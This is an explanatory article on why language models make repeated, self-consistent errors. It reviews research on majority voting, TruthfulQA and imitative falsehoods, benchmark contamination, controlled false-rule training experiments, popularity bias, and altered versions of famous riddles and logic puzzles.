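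Another rule used token entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. The program averaged it over each whole response and treated a low average as a sign of a confident answer. This rule didn't improve on voting either. Qwen's responses averaged 602 tokens, only one of which was the answer letter. The average entropy was 0.2232 with that token and 0.2237 without it, so the rule mostly measured how predictable the wording was.

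Looking only at the answer letter didn't solve the problem. In a typical sample that disagreed with the majority, the model gave its own letter odds of at least 780 million to one over the next best, apparently because the chain of thought had already settled the answer. Across different questions, right answers had very high odds slightly more often than wrong ones (82% against 76%). But a vote has to choose between samples for the same question, and among those there was no clear difference between right and wrong answers.

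Weighting the vote by signals of this kind doesn't improve it much either. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tried seven confidence-based methods with eight open models on five tests. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain majority vote. The weighted and plain votes gave the same result 98.5% of the time.

### Stronger models and easier tests

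Strong models can also make the same mistake in every sample, but the evidence is mixed. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 77 questions from the April 2025 LSAT, the American law school admission test, and drew five samples per question. For the six strongest models, all five samples agreed on 92% to 97% of the questions. GPT-5 got two questions wrong both with a single sample and with a vote. Ku reports that the strong models' few errors recurred in all five samples, but voting corrected one or two answers for three of these models, so some errors in a first sample can't have recurred in all five.

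On 1,037 older LSAT questions, voting raised GPT-5's accuracy from 97.3% to 99.0%. It corrected 18 of about 28 errors and introduced no new ones, so most of GPT-5's errors on this larger set were not systematic. More samples would probably not correct the 10 or so that remained. Ku treats the gain as negligible, and it is small as a share of all the questions, but GPT-5 had few errors to correct.

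In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering*, Saluru (2026) found that a vote among several runs can score lower than a single run. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 172 multiple-choice questions about things that short videos imply but don't show. Three runs at temperature 0 scored 76.1%, 78.5% and 80.2%, and a vote among them scored 77.4%. Saluru explains that the same misreading of a video often appeared in two or three of the runs.

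Comparing the vote with the best run exaggerates the harm, because nobody knows which run is best until the answers have been marked. The three runs averaged 78.3%, about one or two questions better than the vote, and a difference that small could easily be chance. A larger set of 1,001 questions gives firmer evidence of systematic errors. All three runs agreed on 794 of them, but a single run was right on only about 670, so at least 120 or so of the unanimous answers must have been wrong, or roughly one in seven.

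Most of the high error rates in this section come from models that are small or date from 2025 or earlier, so they shouldn't be applied directly to newer models. Suppose a model is right on 90% of GPQA Diamond, and high agreement multiplies its odds of being right by 1.2, as it did for GPT-4.1. Its high-agreement answers would then be wrong about 8% of the time, rather than 48%. Almost all of that improvement would come from the model's higher overall accuracy, not from agreement.

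### When agreement is informative

Agreement between samples is a better sign that an answer is right when the model is fairly accurate and the question has many possible answers. Althoubi measured how well agreement separates right from wrong answers, using eight samples per question. The AUROC was 0.92 to 0.96 for Qwen3 models on MATH500, where answers are open-ended, and 0.61 to 0.80 for the eight models tested on GPQA Diamond. GPQA Diamond questions have only four options, so even random errors often coincide. Althoubi also found that turning on a reasoning mode reduces errors but makes the remaining ones more alike.

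Multiple choice also limits how well any confidence measure can do, because a lucky guess looks just like an unlucky one. Let *a* be the model's accuracy and *c* the chance of guessing right. If the model either knows an answer or guesses at random, the share of answers it knows is

*K* = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

and the highest possible AUROC is

*K* / *a* + ½ × (1 − *K*) × *c* / *a*

The first term covers questions the model answers correctly without guessing, and a perfect measure would always rank these answers above wrong ones. The second covers lucky guesses, which even a perfect measure would rank above wrong answers only half the time. Gemma-3-12B was right on 38.6% of GPQA Diamond, so it answered about 18% of the questions correctly without guessing, and more than half of its right answers were lucky guesses. Its highest possible AUROC was therefore 0.735. Agreement achieved 0.605,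 which is still weak, but less weak than it would seem if the maximum were 1.

Agreement can also save computing time. In Ding's simulation, a rule that stops sampling once the answers reach a consensus used about 20 samples per question instead of 50, with the same error rate. The agreement rule in *When Self-Consistency Backfires* needed only 63% to 71% of the samples.

Low agreement can show which questions are worth a second attempt, provided that the second attempt is more accurate. Saluru sent the 31 video questions on which Gemini's runs disagreed to Claude Opus 4.8, and the score rose to 82.0%. When Ding simulated sending low-agreement questions from smaller models to GPT-4.1, the best result was 36%, compared with 40% from using mini for every question. Sending questions to GPT-4.1 didn't help because it wasn't more accurate than mini.

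### Is a repeated error a misconception?

A model can give the same wrong answer in every sample even when few people hold that false belief. Few people have any opinion about the questions in GPQA Diamond, but the question writers designed the wrong options to be plausible, and a model can reach one of them through the same faulty step each time. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) identifies six GPQA Diamond questions on which stronger models tended to choose the same plausible wrong option, while weaker ones answered almost at random. A model may need some knowledge of the subject to make these mistakes.

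A model can give a false answer with high certainty even to a question it can otherwise answer correctly. *HACK* (2025) examined false answers to questions of this kind and found that 9% to 43% came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. An earlier paper, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), reported 10% to 40%. In both papers, a larger share of right answers than of false ones came with high certainty.

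Occasionally the answer key is wrong. The experts who checked GPQA Diamond for *FindTheFlaws* (2025) disagreed with the question writers on some items and marked seven of the 198 questions as unreliable. Those seven could account for about a third of the errors of a model that misses only 20 questions, though they make little difference for a model that misses 100.

Tan and colleagues suggest that self-consistent errors may come from misconceptions common in the training data, or from biases introduced later, when developers train a model on example answers. They didn't test either cause. To show that a model is repeating a popular misconception, researchers need questions whose popular false answer they already know.

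## Why do models repeat false beliefs that many people hold?

Training makes a model good at predicting what people write, whether or not it is true. Suppose that 70% of the texts that answer some question give a popular myth and 30% give the truth. Developers train the model to keep its average loss low, where the loss on each text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the model gives the myth a probability of *p* and the truth the rest, its average loss is

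−0.7 log *p* − 0.3 log(1 − *p*)

Suppose 70% of the training text that answers a question repeats a myth and the other 30% gives the correct answer. If a model gives the myth with probability *p*, its average loss on this text is −0.7 ln *p* − 0.3 ln(1 − *p*). This loss is lowest at *p* = 0.7, where it equals 0.61. A model that gave the myth only 10% of the time would be right far more often, but its loss would be 1.64. The model that fits this text best therefore gives the myth 70% of the time, and a majority vote over 21 samples returns the myth about 97% of the time.

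Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, call a false answer of this kind an imitative falsehood, meaning one that is highly likely given the model's training text. They contrast it with ordinary failures to learn, such as GPT-3 answering 14812 when asked for 1241 × 123, which is 152,643. People don't commonly give 14812 as the product, so a model that learned its training text better would be less likely to make this mistake, but it would be more likely to repeat a myth.

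### The TruthfulQA test

Lin and colleagues measured imitative falsehoods with 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, GPT-3 answered that it can help, and when asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, it answered that you could get arthritis.

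The researchers tested their first questions on the largest version of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. They randomly sampled several answers to each question and removed the questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used this experience to write 380 more questions, which they didn't test. The filter made the test harder for GPT-3 in particular, but the myth wasn't necessarily GPT-3's most common answer to the questions that passed, because a question also passed if only some of the sampled answers were wrong.

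An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" is truthful. The researchers scored separately whether an answer was informative. They ran the models at temperature 0 and judged the answers themselves. A person with internet access, who answered 250 of the questions at a suggested two minutes each, was truthful 94% of the time. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful 58% of the time. Only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

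Larger models were generally less truthful. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model generated "You smash a mirror", and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The first answer is true but useless, so some of the small models' advantage came from vague answers. Vagueness can't explain the whole gap, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version of the test, although no model did significantly better than guessing on that version.

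A model can also fail such a question for reasons unrelated to the myth, such as odd phrasing. To check this, Lin and colleagues turned each question into ordinary trivia of the same form by changing one to three words. Larger models did better on these control questions. The researchers also paraphrased the original questions, and scores hardly changed. The GPT-Neo/J models still got worse with size, even though nobody had filtered the questions against them. These results make phrasing an unlikely cause of most of the errors. The researchers acknowledge that the results are weaker evidence against other causes related to a question's meaning.

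### What happened to the trend

The trend has since reversed. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 post, the test's creators report that the highest-scoring models are now often the most capable ones. They introduced a version in which the model chooses between one true and one false answer, and estimated that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model they tried, was close to human level. (They had no human score for this version.)

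Part of the reason is post-training, in which developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it further on example answers and ratings of its responses. Among models of similar general ability, those without post-training score substantially lower on TruthfulQA. But scores now seem to rise with size even without post-training, which the simple account of imitation doesn't predict. The post doesn't explain this, but larger models may be better at recognizing from a question's wording that it concerns a myth, and so at predicting a correction.

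It's hard to say how well the newest models do on the test. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top score on one public leaderboard in May 2026 was 66.9%, by Granite 3.3 8B Instruct. A model with 8 billion parameters is small by current standards, so the leaderboard is a poor guide to what the strongest models can do. Its scores also can't be compared directly with the two-choice results.

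Namjoo and colleagues found that true answers in the two-choice version can often be identified by their wording alone. They trained a simple classifier on six features of the wording, such as an answer's length and number of negations, and it picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy without seeing the questions. According to the paper's project page, *judging by the cover*, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Some of this difference is unavoidable, since "No" is often the right reply to a question about a myth, but a model could learn this pattern without learning which beliefs are false. Namjoo and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Qwen3-4B, trained on the answers alone, reached 83% accuracy.

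The original multiple-choice version had a similar weakness. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on it with the question hidden. However, models don't necessarily use such shortcuts. When the test's creators compared the old version with their new one, models ranked very similarly on both, and nearly all scored higher on the new one, which has no extra wrong options to give the answer away.

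Contamination makes high scores even harder to interpret. TruthfulQA has been public since 2021, so its questions and answers can end up in a model's training text, and the model can then recall them. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained ten open models on the questions of five tests, including TruthfulQA. The models had first passed three checks for contamination. Scores rose in the vast majority of cases, while the models' general ability stayed about the same. The researchers also tried 20 ways of rewriting the questions, including paraphrase and translation, but none resisted contamination significantly better than the unchanged questions on every one of the five tests.

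Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, cites evidence that TruthfulQA is contaminated, though the extent surely differs between models. A high score today may therefore mean that a model rejects popular myths in general, or only that it has memorized the answers to this benchmark. *HalluLens* (2025) also reports that some of the benchmark's reference answers are wrong or out of date.

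### One false rule and many random errors

Web text is too messy to show how much a model's answers depend on how errors are distributed. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on text in which he controlled every error. The main set contained 5,000 math problems, each appearing twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The wrong solutions contained random errors in one condition, and in the other they followed the same false rule for every problem of a given type.

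Krestnikov then measured how the model divided its probability between the right solution and all the wrong ones that the error generator could have produced:

share = *P*(right) / (*P*(right) + Σᵢ *P*(wrongᵢ))

Right and wrong solutions were equally common, so a model that reproduced their frequencies would have a share of 50%. The table shows averages over four training runs. The middle column compares the right solution only with the one random error that appeared in the training text.

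| Parameters | Right vs. all possible random errors | Right vs. the one random error in training | Right vs. the false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the model gave right solutions 59.0% of the probability when the alternatives were random errors. It did not favor right solutions over ones that followed the false rule at any size. The last column is slightly below 50% mostly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter texts tend to be more probable. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the figure at 86 million parameters was 49.3%. The low figures for small models in the first column don't show a preference for errors either, because a small model gives some probability to wrong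 solutions it has never seen, and there were 12 possible ones per problem on average.

As in the earlier comparison of Questions A and B, whether the right answer wins a vote depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. Random errors are split among different answers, while a false rule puts them all on one. Even for the smallest model, which was right only 18.6% of the time, each possible random error averaged about 7%, so the right answer could still win. If a single false rule caused all the errors, the right answer would need more than half the probability to win.

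Another of Krestnikov's experiments shows this directly. He trained models with 3.5 million parameters on text whose wrong solutions followed either a single false rule or one picked at random from several for each problem. He then measured how often the model assigned a higher probability per token to the right solution than to a wrong one.

| False rules | Right solution beats one wrong solution | Right solution's share against all of them |
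|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.0% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 79.1% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 83.1% | 41.8% |
| 10 | 90.1% | 38.7% |

With two false rules instead of one, the right solution had the same share but won 79% of the comparisons, up from 47%. This happened because the probability of wrong answers was split into two parts, each usually smaller than the right answer's probability, and not because the model had become better at telling right from wrong.

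In the first version of the paper, Krestnikov attributed this jump to compression, arguing that models favor whichever set of answers compresses better. Predicting text well is mathematically equivalent to compressing it, and a consistent rule takes less space to store than a separate error for every problem. This would explain why models favor the truth over random errors but not over a coherent falsehood. He withdrew the argument after measuring the share. He now says that compression motivated the experiments but that they have not established it as the mechanism.

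A second test also failed to support the idea that models prefer what is easier to compress. The false rule in this test added a number from a fixed table to the first multiplication in each problem, and Krestnikov varied the length of the table. If the idea were correct, the right solution's share should have grown with the table, but at 86 million parameters it fell from 55.6% with one number in the table to 51.3% with 64. A table with one number is a single consistent false rule, yet models of every size preferred the right solution to it. Models can therefore learn to prefer the right solution to a consistent error, although they didn't with the main false rules. The difference may be that this rule leaves the rest of the solution correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation.

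The main contrast held in larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. The right solution's share was 54.5% to 56.8% against random errors and 49.3% to 50.7% against one false rule. Krestnikov also tested something closer to ordinary facts by consistently replacing names in Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan". Models trained on equal amounts of real and altered text preferred the real paragraph in 46% to 49% of pairs. All these models are far smaller than commercial ones and had no post-training, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models.

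Popular myths resemble the single false rule in that many people give the same wrong answer. But training text doesn't contain myths and the truth in equal proportion, and frequency had a large effect in these experiments. The model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did.

### Well-known names as wrong answers

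A model can also choose a wrong answer because it is famous, even if nobody believes it. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* with multiple-choice questions whose answers are people, places and other named things. They measured an option's popularity by its Wikipedia page views and changed the three wrong options while keeping the question and the right answer the same. In one example, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois over the correct answer, Marie de' Medici, whose page had fewer views.

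The paper reports that models choose popular wrong answers 66% of the time when every wrong option is better known than the right one. This figure is hard to interpret. In that condition every mistake is a popular wrong answer by design, and the 66% counts choices from the more popular half of the options. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, that measure and the model's accuracy add up to 109%, which shouldn't be possible if the right answer is always the least popular. Accuracy is a safer guide. These results are for 874 questions that require combining several facts:

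| Model | Random wrong options | All better known than the right answer | All less known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0% | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2% | 31.1% | 30.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65.1% | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | 64.6% |

Famous wrong options barely affected the three small open models, but they lowered Claude's and Gemini's scores by 6 to 7 points. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that some famous names are easy to rule out because they have little to do with the question. When a question combined one very famous wrong option with two moderately known ones, the open models' scores fell by 4 to 6 points.

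For the open models, the researchers took the letter with the highest probability. With no chain of thought, that letter would also win a vote over many sampled answers, so voting couldn't have corrected these errors. The models do favor famous names in some of these tests, but much less than the headline figure suggests. This bias also differs from repeating a popular myth, since hardly anyone holds a false belief about Marguerite of Valois.

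### When corrections outweigh the myth

Models can do better than people on well-known myths. In *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, Koopman and Zuccon (2025) asked four models whether 50 popular statements about psychology were true. The statements come from a 2009 book that debunks them, and include the claims that we use only 10% of our brains and that people are either left-brained or right-brained. Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Llama 4 model each accepted 8% of the statements, Llama 3.3 70B accepted 22%, and GPT-4o accepted 24%. In two sets of answers from an earlier study, people accepted 63% and 51%.

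The test somewhat overstates what the models know, because the expected answer to all 50 statements was "False". A model that tends to answer "False" would do well regardless of what it had learned about psychology. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models simply copy the average person's beliefs.

Models don't have to repeat common false beliefs, because they learn from what people write, and people's reasons for writing about a myth differ from their reasons for believing it. Someone who thinks we use only 10% of our brains rarely has a reason to write about it, while someone who knows better may write a whole article. A model's answer also depends on how the question is worded. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 web pages that mention the 10% claim, 700 repeat it and 300 correct it. If 20 of the 700 and 200 of the 300 first ask whether the claim is true, the myth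 follows that question on only 20 of 220 pages, or about 9%. A model trained on these pages could repeat the myth in a story about brain power but reject it when asked directly.

Koopman and Zuccon say the models may have seen more text against the myths than for them, but they couldn't check because most developers don't disclose their training data. Post-training is another possible reason. The models had learned both sides, since they could write passages for and against each myth. Koopman and Zuccon then asked about each myth again with one of these passages in the prompt. With a passage against the myth, GPT-4o accepted 8% of the myths and the other three models accepted none. With a passage in favor, acceptance rose to 65% for the Llama 3 model, 51% for Gemini and 41% for GPT-4o, but only 4% for Llama 4. Adding "I truly believe" before the statement also generally made models accept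 more myths.

A model is most likely to repeat a myth when few people have written corrections of it, or when the question resembles text that repeats the myth more than text that corrects it. The model's most common answer can therefore change with the prompt, even though its training hasn't changed.

### Voting on questions about myths

Apart from a test of the "surprisingly popular" rule, covered in a later section, no published experiment seems to draw many samples from one model on questions about popular myths, count the votes and report how often the myth wins. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) came closest in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*. They drew eight answers to each TruthfulQA question. Ordinary vote counting doesn't work on full-sentence answers, so they asked the same model to choose the answer most consistent with the others. A separate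 model, trained on human judgments, graded the results.

| Model | One random answer truthful | Most consistent answer truthful |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-L | 62.9% | 67.7% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 80.6% | 82.5% |

Choosing the most consistent answer helped on average, and the gain didn't come from vaguer answers. PaLM 2-L gave informative answers more often than before (99.0% against 94.6%), and gpt-3.5-turbo did so about as often. So myths didn't dominate these models' answers to most of the questions. But the paper reports only averages, so the method could still make the myth more likely on a minority of questions. Both models are also several generations old.

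In a newer experiment on other kinds of question, voting helped less. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, drew 25 samples per question from each of five open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters. The questions all had two possible answers and covered common sense, general facts, expert knowledge and future events. Neither majority voting nor any of four other ways of combining the answers was consistently more accurate than a single sample. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 changed the most common answer in only 2.9% of cases, so the extra randomness rarely overturned a wrong majority. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that voting often amplifies "shared misconceptions", but none of their question sets is a collection of popular myths.

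## Why do models answer the familiar puzzle and not the altered one?

In a well-known riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that Friday is the name of his horse. If the riddle is altered so that he leaves on Monday, it needs no trick answer, because Monday is three days after Friday. A language model may still bring up the horse.

The two versions differ by one word, so nearly all of the altered version matches the original riddle. On the web, the answer about the horse follows the original wording many times. Unlike a popular myth, that answer is true, but only for the original riddle. Hardly anyone writes down the altered version, because it needs no explaining, so the closest match in the training text ends with the horse. To answer the altered version correctly, the model has to give the one changed word more weight than all the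 familiar words around it.

### The Riddle Riddle study

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. One riddle describes something that lives if you feed it and dies if you give it water. The answer is fire. In the altered version it thrives on water, so the answer could be a plant but not fire. In their version of the cowboy riddle, he arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday.

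They asked nine models all 60 questions, ten times each at a temperature of 1, and requested one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. They report that no model used a reasoning mode. Another model graded the responses, and its grades closely matched those of a person who checked 240 of them. On average, the models were right 84.9% of the time on the original riddles and 50.7% on the altered versions.

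| Model | Riddles recalled almost word for word | Right on riddles | Right on altered versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |
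| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |

The graders scored fairly generously, accepting any answer that logically worked, including one in which a horse named Sunday carries the cowboy out of town on a Monday. Even so, about 91% of the models' errors on altered riddles came from treating the riddle as a trick question when a literal answer was enough.

The second column comes from a memory test in which the researchers gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. A model can hardly do this unless it has seen the riddle before. The better a model recalled a riddle, the more often it answered that riddle correctly and the less often it answered the altered version correctly. An increase in recall of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.43 on the riddle and by 0.76 on the altered version. For a model that would otherwise be right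 half the time on an altered riddle, that increase would lower its accuracy to 43%.

That is a modest effect, and a model that recalls a riddle can still answer the altered version correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, yet it was right on 86% of the altered versions and Opus on only 35%. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Newer or larger models didn't always do better. GPT-5.4 scored slightly below GPT-4.1, and Opus scored far below the smaller Haiku.

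The researchers also gave 100 adults three original riddles and three altered ones each. Unlike the models, people did better on the altered riddles, answering 80.5% correctly compared with 50.5% of the originals. The researchers removed responses from people who already knew the riddle, so few of the remaining answers could have come from memory. The result shows that the altered riddles are easy for people who don't already know the originals, but it doesn't show how people who know the horse answer would do.

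### How often would a vote fail?

Fascendini and colleagues report averages over the ten responses, not how often all ten gave the same wrong answer. Their averages still set a minimum for how many riddles lacked a majority of right answers. Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 104 right answers in roughly 300 responses to altered riddles. A majority takes six right responses out of ten, so 104 right answers are enough for at most 17 riddles. On the other 13 or more, at least half of the responses were wrong. Most of the errors came from looking for a trick, and a well-known riddle usually has one well-known trick, so many of the wrong responses probably agreed with each other.

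*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) gives more direct evidence of repeated failure. It tested eight Claude and GPT models on 100 questions whose tempting answer is wrong, some of which resemble the question of whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. On three of them, all eight models were wrong in every run.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, was right in 80.3% of its responses and right every time on 74 of the 100 questions. We can use these figures to estimate how many questions it always got wrong. The paper says that each question was run ten times, but it also gives a total of 300 responses per model, which means three runs. With three runs, the model gave 241 right answers, 222 of them on those 74 questions. The other 19 were spread over the remaining 26 questions, with at most two on each, so between 10 and 19 of these questions had at least one right answer and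 between 7 and 16 had none. More samples would be unlikely to help much on the questions with no right answers, although the wrong answers to a question may have differed.

### Making a puzzle easier can lower the score

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) altered 97 well-known logic puzzles so that the answers became obvious. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colors meet, both turn into the third color. Can they all end up the same color? They can't, and proving it takes some work with remainders. The altered version starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Each purple one can then meet a yellow one, and all 30 turn maroon.

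Every model did worse on the easy versions. GPT-4o fell from 75.3% to 19.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 93.8% to 62.9%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from 87.6% to 74.2%. Four people graded the answers by hand.

To check whether the models were just bad at the easy logic, the researchers rewrote 64 of the altered puzzles in a new setting with the same logic. The chameleons became football fans who switch teams when they meet, with 31 fans each for Spurs and Arsenal and 49 for Chelsea. All nine models in this comparison did better on the reworded puzzles than on the altered ones. Five of them are shown here.

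| Model | Original puzzle | Altered puzzle | Altered puzzle in new wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67% | 55% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

The familiar wording therefore accounts for part of the failure, but even in new wording these models missed 20% to 48% of puzzles that are meant to be obvious. The rewriting may also have made some puzzles clearer, since two language models wrote the new versions before people checked them.

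The solutions often contained leftovers from the original puzzle. Of the reasoning model o1's 97 solutions, 38 had them, and 22 of those gave a wrong answer by repeating the original solution almost exactly. On the altered chameleon puzzle, o1 reused the original's remainder argument but still got the right answer. It found that nothing ruled out a single color and answered yes, without mentioning the simple pairing that makes the answer obvious.

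*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) found a similar drop with 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. Leading models were nearly perfect on the originals. On the variants, o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%, all at temperature 0.

One variant concerns a condemned man who must choose between three rooms. In the original, the lions in the third room haven't eaten for three years, so they are dead and the room is safe. In the variant, they haven't eaten for three days. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all still gave the third room as their answer, with the false explanation that lions can't survive three days without food.

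These scores probably make the models look somewhat worse than they are, because some of the expected answers are debatable. The first room in the lion puzzle is "full of fireplace of raging fires", and the expected answer is that this room is safest because the fire is in a fireplace, which many people would dispute. In another variant, a dog crosses a river in heavy rain without wetting its fur, and the expected answer is that the dog is bald. The paper says that models do much worse than people on the variants, but it gives no human score.

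### How a reasoning model argues away the change

A long chain of thought gives a model more opportunity to use the changed detail, but also more opportunity to explain it away. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an altered puzzle about breeding rabbits. In the original, each mature pair produces another pair every month, so the population follows the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on). In the altered version, the rabbits are permanently infertile, so their number never changes. A model without a reasoning mode answered correctly, but a reasoning model dismissed that reading as trivial, interpreted "permanently infertile" as temporarily infertile, and went back to the Fibonacci sequence. When another question stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, the reasoning model treated the statement as a typo.

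The researchers wrote 80 puzzles of this kind and drew 16 samples per question. Four of the models could answer with their reasoning mode on or off:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% |

Qwen3-32B usually started from the altered puzzle's conditions and then drifted toward the familiar solution, so its loss of accuracy didn't come from overlooking the change. A grading model judged whether the first 15 paragraphs of each response reflected the puzzle's actual conditions. They did in 96% of Qwen3-32B's responses with reasoning on and 84% with reasoning off. In wrong responses from reasoning models, the later paragraphs resembled the original puzzle's solution more than the earlier ones did.

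Jang and colleagues also altered problems from the AIME math competition. When they cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning after 2,000 tokens, its accuracy rose from 29.6% to 51.5% on the altered problems but fell from 72.8% to 28.7% on the originals. A user who doesn't know whether a problem has been altered therefore can't rely on shorter reasoning to improve accuracy.

The math results are less reliable than the puzzle results. A language model proposed the altered problems, and although another model and a person checked them, three of the six printed as samples are faulty. The first is to solve (*x*² + 2*x* + 1)/(*x*² − 1) = 2, and the answer key includes *x* = −1, which makes the denominator zero. The second is to find the smallest value of *a* + *b*, but *b* can be any number greater than 1, so there is no smallest value. The third is to find the smallest positive value of (*abc* − *def*)/(*ghi*),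 where the letters stand for the numbers 1 to 9 and *a* to *f* are six consecutive numbers in any order. The answer key gives 1/36, but (2 × 3 × 5 − 1 × 4 × 6)/(7 × 8 × 9) is 1/84, which is smaller.

Other evidence is more favorable to reasoning. In both *PHANTOM RECALL* and the test by Malek and colleagues, o3 did far better than GPT-4o, although this compares two different models rather than one model at two settings. On Jang and colleagues' altered MATH500 problems, OpenAI's o4-mini improved from 26.5% at the lowest reasoning effort to 38.5% at the highest. Whether reasoning helps with altered puzzles seems to depend on the model, and perhaps on how its developer trained it to reason.

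### Could the model be assuming a misprint?

Researchers often take these failures as evidence that models match patterns instead of reasoning. But even a person who can reason may see one wrong word in a famous riddle, suspect a slip, and answer the riddle that the sender probably meant. People often do this with misspelled names and search terms.

A rough calculation shows when it would be sensible to assume a misprint. Suppose 1,000 people send the cowboy riddle, and 990 mean the original while 10 mean the altered version. If one in a hundred of the 990 types the wrong final day, there are about 10 misprints. A random wrong day is Monday only one time in six, so fewer than two of the misprints produce the altered puzzle. People who send the altered puzzle therefore mean what they wrote about 86% of the time. But if only one person in 1,000 means the altered version, this falls to about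 38%, and a misprint becomes the better guess. Hardly anyone sends trivial versions of riddles except to test a model, so the guess isn't absurd.

Fascendini and colleagues consider a related objection, that it is statistically rational to look for a trick in a question that has the form of a riddle. They respond that this only renames the failure, because the models still don't check whether the content calls for a trick. This doesn't adequately answer the misprint reply, since a reader has to check the content before suspecting a misprint. The researchers' test also left little room for a careful response, because the prompt demanded one definitive answer and the grading instructions counted a response with two answers as wrong. A model that answered the question as written and then mentioned the famous version would have received no credit.

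The improvement with new wording doesn't show which explanation is correct either. A puzzle about football fans has no famous original that the model could recall or the sender could have mistyped, so both explanations predict higher scores.

Jang and colleagues' test comes closer to separating these explanations. They told Qwen3-32B that the altered AIME problems contained no typos and that it must follow the instructions as written. If the model had been correcting what it took to be typos, most of the errors should have disappeared. Across three versions of the prompt, accuracy rose from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.6%, still far below the 72.8% on the original problems. With only 34 problems, the smaller gains could be due to chance. Suspected typos may explain some of the errors, but probably not most, unless faulty problems account for much of the gap.

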